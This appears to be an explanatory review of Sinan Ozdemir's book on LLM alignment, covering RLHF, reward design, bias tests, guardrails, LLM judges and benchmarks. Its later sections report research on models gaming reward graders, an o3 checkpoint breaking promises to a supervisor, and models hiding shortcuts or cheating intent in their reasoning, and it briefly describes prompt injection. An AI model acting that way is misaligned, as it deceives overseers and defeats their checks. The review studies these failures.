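Ozdemir compared three versions of the Llama 2 chatbot for the newsletter: the raw model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model after reinforcement learning. In a sample he admits is "relatively cherry picked", the raw model failed to answer the question, the fine-tuned model answered it, and the final model gave the chattiest answer. On a test set of conversations, reinforcement learning raised the average reward and made the scores much less variable, a change Ozdemir reports was statistically significant.

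These results show that the training raised the reward model's scores, as the algorithm is designed to do. They are weaker evidence that people would prefer the new replies, since Ozdemir doesn't report a fresh comparison by human readers. The lower variability could mean that SAWYER stopped giving bad answers, or that it settled into one style that the reward model scores highly.

The two trained versions were about equally accurate on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and on the world religions questions in MMLU. Ozdemir had not expected high scores and ran the tests to show what reinforcement learning can and cannot improve. He concludes that reinforcement learning can make a model's conversation more human-like but doesn't inherently make it more accurate.

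This conclusion is fair for SAWYER, whose reward came from people's preferences among chat replies, but it doesn't hold for reinforcement learning in general. In his 2026 RLHF Book slides, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert lists training on verifiable tasks alongside preference training and connects such methods with better reasoning in models like OpenAI's o1. When a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, the reward can favour correct answers directly.

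To teach a model facts, Ozdemir recommends supervised fine-tuning on questions paired with their answers. He does this in the book when he updates SAWYER with "fresh knowledge" after the reinforcement learning stage.

### Rewards without people

On the podcast, Ozdemir says that "any kind of classifier" can supply the reward, so it doesn't have to come from human preferences. He demonstrates this in Chapter 9 with FLAN-T5, which he wanted to write news summaries that were neutral in tone and grammatically correct. He presented the project in October 2023 in AI Office Hours' *Harnessing LLM Alignment*.

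The reward is a weighted sum of scores from two ready-made classifiers. One classifies grammar as acceptable or not. The other classifies sentiment, and Ozdemir uses its raw score for the neutral category. "Hello" gets 0.85, "I love you!" gets −0.75 and "I hate you" gets −0.57, so the reward discourages affection as well as hostility. Ozdemir then uses PPO to train FLAN-T5 on the combined score, again with a penalty for diverging from the original model.

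Both scores rose on the validation articles, though Ozdemir calls the increase subtle. The trained model used words such as "announced" where the original had used "scrapped", and it summarised about as well as before.

That change of wording also shows a weakness in the reward. Scrapping a plan is more specific than announcing one, so a more neutral word can make a summary less informative or even wrong. Neither classifier compares the summary with the article. The drift penalty helps preserve what FLAN-T5 already does well, but nothing in the reward favours accuracy. A developer using this method for real news would need to add a check against the source.

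Chapter 8 ends with Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022 and Ozdemir calls "A Step Toward Self-Alignment". People write a list of principles, which a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. Developers fine-tune the model on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of new answers using the same principles, and developers train a reward model on its choices. Reinforcement learning follows much as it does for SAWYER, with AI feedback replacing some of the human feedback.

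Ozdemir's "step toward" is apt, because people still choose the principles. Anthropic's original version also used human preferences to train for helpfulness, and AI feedback to train for harmlessness. The method reduces human labelling, but a developer still has to decide whom the model is aligned to, which is the question that opens the chapter.

### When a higher reward is not better behaviour

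Ozdemir promised that his SAWYER workshop would cover why higher rewards aren't always good. He makes a similar point in *Beyond Benchmarks*, where he quotes Goodhart's law ("When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure"), but he applies it there to public tests rather than to reward models.

In remarks that Simon Willison reposted on his blog in August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check". He said it scores what looks good to people rather than whether an answer solves the problem, and that if training goes on too long, the chatbot learns to exploit it. The drift penalty and stopping training early both limit this, and a better reward model would reduce it.

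In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a problem that a better reward model might not solve. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores it, and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. SAWYER could become too chatty without representing a grader, because training made high-scoring replies more common. A developer could notice the chattiness by reading those replies, but a reward-seeking model may behave exactly as its developers want as long as the grader rewards that behaviour.

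To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models had learned about their graders. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader preferred one behaviour and users or company leaders preferred the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy follows the grader's preference as described in its own documents, the model is reward-seeking on that task. Putting the claims in a prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

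They tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. The method identified the right target in most cases, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four coding evaluations.

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly on average across 14 evaluations, though the rise was clear on some and uncertain on others. The models' choices changed much less when users, leaders and an invented EU law conflicted, which suggests that later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to every authority.

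The most striking result came from an honesty task in which a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, then must choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded completion and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when those preferences were reversed. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so most of its gap came from it becoming more honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

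The results come from unfinished models, so they don't show that the released o3 behaves this way. They are even less direct evidence about SAWYER, a much smaller model that Ozdemir trained on chat preferences rather than on large numbers of automatically graded tasks. A developer who follows the book should worry first about whether the reward measures the right thing.

The results show a weakness in defining alignment by behaviour alone. When the grader appeared to reward honesty, the late o3 checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time and would have looked fairly well aligned by Ozdemir's definition. More training with an accurate grader might not have helped, because a model that correctly anticipates the grader earns the same reward as one that shares its developers' aims. Højmark and colleagues revealed the difference by changing what the model had learned about the grader. Ozdemir's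 comparisons of rewards and benchmark scores were not designed to detect it.

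## Bias, safety checks and evaluation

In the Chapter 8 section "Alignment as a Bias Mitigator", Ozdemir asks Llama 2 what kinds of jobs men and women enjoy and excel at. The index in InformIT's sample lists the prompt among the book's code examples, so readers can rerun it on other models. Asking the same question about two groups and comparing the answers is one of the simplest tests for bias. A model trained on text in which most nurses are women and most engineers are men is likely to repeat that pattern.

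The test is also easy to pass. Its subject is obvious, so a developer can train a model to answer the question politely without changing how it treats men and women elsewhere. In *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (2025), Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues gave eight aligned models indirect tasks, such as pairing words with social groups or deciding which of two people should do which activity. Models that could pass direct tests of prejudice still tended to assign women to the humanities and men to science. A developer of recruitment software would learn more from testing it with identical applications under different names than from asking Ozdemir's question.

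In his January 2024 newsletter, Ozdemir describes a bias he encountered when he asked GPT-4 to help him plan a wedding outfit. He asked for a picture of the clothes on a mannequin, then for a mannequin several trouser sizes larger and a few inches shorter, to match his own build. The figure stayed slim and chiselled. When he asked for an extra arm growing out of its head, he got robot arms, but he never got a stouter mannequin. He says this wasn't a research study, and one conversation can't show how often the problem occurs. He suggests that companies advertise the known limits of such products along with their abilities.

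### Whose values correct the bias

Mitja Kara, writing for an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, argues for aligning models with society's values. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text as people wrote it, including stereotypes, so developers have to correct for them at some stage.

Ozdemir's example of a correction is value-targeted data, and the book's index refers to PALMS, the "Process for Adapting Language Models to Society". Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison published the method in 2021 while at OpenAI. They chose sensitive topics, wrote down how a model should respond to each, and wrote 80 short question-and-answer texts that followed those positions. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on the texts. Human raters found that the fine-tuned models kept to the stated positions better than the originals did. The fine-tuned models' output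 was also less toxic. The effect was greater in larger models. The value-targeted models also did better than control models fine-tuned on ordinary well-written prose, so good writing alone doesn't explain the result.

A small company could write eighty texts in a week or two, which makes the method practical, but it would take just as little work to teach a model values that most people would reject. Solaiman and Dennison drew their positions, including opposition to unhealthy beauty standards, from human rights law and Western movements for equality.

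The main objection to alignment is that it replaces the biases of the training data with the values of whoever writes the examples. Critics gained an example in February 2024, when Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, and it had produced images of racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era. Ozdemir mentions Gemini in the same section of the book.

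But a model without this training isn't neutral either. Rebecca Johnson and colleagues found that GPT-3 shifted foreign texts towards American views, and they compared the shifts with public opinion in the World Values Survey. They also pointed to GPT-3's training data, which was overwhelmingly in English, so the model could pick up American values without anyone choosing them. The objection is therefore a poor reason to skip this training, though it does give a developer good reason to publish the values it trains for, as Solaiman and Dennison did. Their results support the claim that alignment can reduce a bias that someone has named and measured, but Bai's results suggest that other biases can survive it.

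### Checks around the model

Training makes harmful replies rarer but doesn't rule them out, so Ozdemir adds checks outside the model in Chapter 6. O'Reilly's *Advanced Prompt Engineering* shows that the chapter opens with prompt injection, in which an attacker manipulates the text a model receives to make the model depart from the developer's instructions. This is possible because the model receives those instructions and the user's text as one sequence of tokens, with no firm boundary between them. OWASP, a software security organisation, puts prompt injection first in its list of LLM security risks. Trusting a model's output without checking it is second in the version of the list that LMU, a university in Los Angeles, reproduces for its students.

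Ozdemir's output check uses BART-MNLI, an open model that performs natural language inference (NLI). This is the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis. The chatbot's reply serves as the premise, and the hypothesis is a sentence such as "This text is offensive." The model produces a score for entailment (the reply supports the hypothesis), one for contradiction and one for neither. A common way to get a probability is to drop the third score and compare the other two:

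p(offensive) = e^entailment / (e^entailment + e^contradiction)

If the entailment score is 2 and the contradiction score is 0, the probability is about 0.88. The program blocks the reply if the threshold is 0.5 but lets it through if the threshold is 0.9. The developer doesn't need to collect offensive replies to train on, and can check for something else by rewriting the hypothesis. The DeepLearning.AI course *Safe and reliable AI via guardrails* uses an NLI model to check whether the retrieved documents support a RAG system's answer.

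Choosing the threshold is harder than it looks in the code. Suppose 10 of 1,000 replies are offensive, and the validator catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It then blocks about 59 replies, about 50 of which are harmless. A higher threshold would block fewer harmless replies but miss more offensive ones.

A threshold of 0.9 is also misleading if the model's probabilities are off. Chapter 12 covers this under calibration: when a well-calibrated model gives a probability of 70%, it is right about 70% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

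ECE = Σ (n_group / N) × |accuracy_group − confidence_group|

If 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 90% but an accuracy of 75%, and the other 40 have an average confidence and accuracy of 60%, the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. Ozdemir applies calibration to classifiers such as Babbage and DistilBERT. A developer would benefit from applying it to the safety validator too, using a few hundred real replies that people have labelled.

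The book also mentions OpenAI's moderation service, which classifies text into categories such as hate and self-harm. Using the service saves work, but the developer has to accept OpenAI's definitions of those categories.

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before the public does. Ozdemir tries it on GPT-3.5 Turbo and recalls Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day in 2016 after users got it to post racist messages. A red team that finds no weaknesses may not have tried the right attack.

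Chapter 3 adds users to this list of safeguards. After getting GPT-3 to play the shop attendant who is hostile to vegans, Ozdemir writes that model makers tend to add content filters and employ human moderators. He says users "must also be responsible and ethical" and consider the effects of what a model does on their behalf. It is fair to ask this of someone who requests hateful text, but the advice is less useful to a customer whom a shop's chatbot insults unprompted, because only the shop and its suppliers can change the bot. Ozdemir seems to recognise this in a caption, where he warns developers that such replies can occur "whether intentional or not".

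### A language model as judge

Checking thousands of replies by hand is slow, so developers often ask a strong language model to grade them. Ozdemir calls this "scale supervision", and for his December 2023 newsletter he tested how closely GPT-4's grades matched people's.

Ozdemir used 4,877 pairs of answers that people had already scored, about 3% of the dataset, and stopped there because the bill was approaching $200. For each pair, he gave GPT-4 the question and both answers and asked for a score from 1 (strong preference for the first answer) to 9 (strong preference for the second), with 5 meaning they were equally good. He asked for the reason before the score to encourage step-by-step reasoning, and used a low temperature to make the scores more consistent.

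The human raters had scored each answer separately, so Ozdemir subtracted the first answer's score from the second's and converted the difference, which could range from −10 to 10, to the same 1–9 scale. GPT-4 exactly matched the converted human score only 6% of the time and came within one point of it 25% of the time.

These figures are very low. Against whole-number human scores, random picks from 1 to 9 would match about 11% of the time and come within a point about a third of the time. GPT-4 can hardly be worse than chance at telling good answers from bad ones, so the result probably has more to do with how it used the scale. The human scores peaked at 5, where people thought the answers were about equal, while GPT-4 mostly avoided the middle. If people gave the first answer 8 and the second 6, a linear conversion would turn the difference of −2 into 4.2 on the 1-to-9 scale. If GPT-4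 then gave a 2, it would agree about which answer was better but still count as wrong on both measures.

Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported in June 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They measured agreement on which answer won, which is a much easier test. Ozdemir doesn't give this agreement rate for his own data, though it would have been the most useful figure for a developer who only wants to know which of two prompts works better.

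His second, more damaging finding is that GPT-4 favoured the first answer in pairs that people had scored equally. Ozdemir calls this positional bias. GPT-4 should often have given these pairs a 5, but it usually picked a winner, and its most common score was 2, nearly twice as common as the next, 7. He doesn't describe running the pairs again in the opposite order, which would have shown whether the first answers were slightly better in some way the human scores missed.

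Later work that reversed the order of the answers makes his reading likely. *Judging the Judges* (2025), by Lin Shi and colleagues, examined 15 judge models and more than 150,000 comparisons. It found that positional bias was not random noise and that it varied greatly between judges and tasks. The bias also depended strongly on the gap in quality between the answers. Close pairs were the most vulnerable, and Ozdemir's pairs had equal scores.

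Two other studies from 2025 tested whether judges can recognise a correct answer. For *JudgeBench*, Sijun Tan and colleagues built difficult pairs in which one answer was objectively right, and GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing. For *No Free Labels*, Michael Krumdick and colleagues had people mark 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. Models graded well on questions they could answer themselves and struggled on the rest. Correct reference answers written by people helped so much that a small model given them agreed with people more than GPT-4o did with machine-written ones.

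The judges in these studies are older than the best models of late 2026, which can answer many more questions and so can probably grade answers to them too. The precautions are still easy to take. A developer can run each pair in both orders, discard verdicts that change with the order, and supply a reference answer where facts matter. Ozdemir advises including varied examples in the prompt, spelling out what makes an answer better, and having a person check a sample. These steps matter most when a judge's verdicts become training data, as in Constitutional AI, because the next model can then learn the judge's bias.

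### The first tool on the list

Ozdemir found a similar bias in agents in November 2024. He wrote simple tasks, such as converting a temperature with Python or adding a row to a spreadsheet, that each called for one of five tools. He gave the tasks to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral, shuffling the list of tools ten times for each task and model.

On average, the models chose the first tool listed 9.51% more often than it was correct, and they chose later tools too rarely. The increase is relative, so if the first tool was correct 20% of the time, the models picked it about 22% of the time. The effect is modest but convincing, because the tools were shuffled and none was always listed first.

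Ozdemir attributes this bias to language models' tendency to neglect the middle of a long prompt, where the later tools often end up. He didn't try moving the whole list of tools to another part of the prompt, so his test is better evidence for the bias than for this explanation. He also points out that a correct final answer can hide poor tool choices. An agent that tries two wrong tools before the right one wastes time and money, and if one of those tools sends emails or makes payments, the mistake may be hard to undo.

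### Benchmarks and probes

On the Super Data Science Podcast in 2024, Ozdemir described benchmarks as standard test sets whose users "more or less agree" that a good score means an aligned model. He added that testing whether a model is factual, hurtful or helpful requires a separate benchmark for each.

By April 2025, Ozdemir was more sceptical of public benchmarks. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, he argues that developers should use public scores to shortlist models and then choose among them with their own tests. One reason is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains the test questions or close copies. He cites an experiment in which researchers rephrased MMLU questions just enough to get past the usual checks for copying. After training on the rephrased questions, Llama 2 could have beaten GPT-4 on the benchmark.

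Another reason is that a benchmark may not be relevant to the team's task. Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, consists mostly of science and mathematics, with a few questions about video games. A high score is weak evidence of how well a model sorts customer complaints, and Ozdemir writes that even 100% wouldn't by itself convince him that a system was superintelligent. The shortlist is a sensible compromise, since no small team can test every model. But it depends on the team's own test being good, and the trouble with his GPT-4 grading test shows how easily a reasonable-looking measure can mislead.

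Chapter 12 ends with a probe for a "world model". Ozdemir fits a linear formula to a model's internal numbers to see whether they contain facts such as a famous person's birth year. In an April 2024 version, the formula explained just over half of the variation in birth years for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with a typical error of 80 years. This shows that the model stores some of this information, but not that it uses it to answer questions.

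### Reasoning as an explanation

In Chapter 3, Ozdemir recommends step-by-step prompting both because it improves answers and because it lets users see how the model reached them. He writes that this "promotes trust in the model's decision-making abilities". It does help with arithmetic, where a reader can check each line and find the one that went wrong.

The steps a model writes out may not be the ones that produced its answer. In May 2023, before either edition came out, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right option was always "A". The models often switched to "A" on new questions and wrote plausible reasons for it without mentioning the pattern.

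*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes how training can make this worse. During one run, Google accidentally applied a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had produced a similar effect on purpose in March 2025. When they penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and kept cheating.

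Written reasoning is still useful despite both results. Before the penalty took effect on Google's model, anyone who read the text could see most of the shortcuts. But even then about one in nine was not visible, so Ozdemir's claim needs qualifying. The steps help a user check an answer, but they are weaker evidence of how the model arrived at it.

In Chapter 8, Ozdemir uses LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to analyze a BERT sentiment classifier without relying on explanations written by a model. LIME removes words from a text at random, runs the classifier on each altered copy, and fits a simple formula that estimates how much each word affected the result. If deleting "she" from a job reference changes the rating, the developer has found a bias. The method works much better for short texts and fixed categories than for long chatbot answers.

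### Risks that the contents and index leave out

Neither the contents list nor the index has an entry for deception, loss of control, catastrophic misuse or regulation. The book may still discuss them, because its index leaves out some subjects it covers. Chapter 3, for instance, discusses people using models to spread hate, but the index has no entry for misuse or hate speech. The index does list Norbert Wiener's 1960 essay "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", which Ozdemir cites in Chapter 8. Wiener warned that people who set a machine going and can't easily stop it had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. Ozdemir therefore touches on loss of control but doesn't seem to have given it a section.

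Among other introductions, IBM's *What is LLM alignment?* discusses chatbots, help with making weapons, and philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclips. Manning's *Sure, I can be unethical*, a chapter in another technical book, is closer to Ozdemir's material and covers inherited bias and the ways aligned behaviour can fail under pressure.

The book's narrow treatment of safety is reasonable for most of Ozdemir's projects. A programmer sorting app reviews with DistilBERT can do nothing about a runaway superintelligence, and discussing it would not have improved the code. The omission is harder to justify for agents, which act on their own choices, and for deception. Ozdemir asks readers to trust tests, and a model that behaves well only when it predicts a reward can pass them.

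The omission of regulation is the hardest to defend, because regulation affects ordinary products. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, a few weeks before the second edition appeared. It classes software for screening job applicants as high-risk and requires the software's makers to examine their data for bias and provide for human oversight. A reader who built a hiring tool after trying the Llama 2 prompt about men's and women's jobs would need to know about these requirements.
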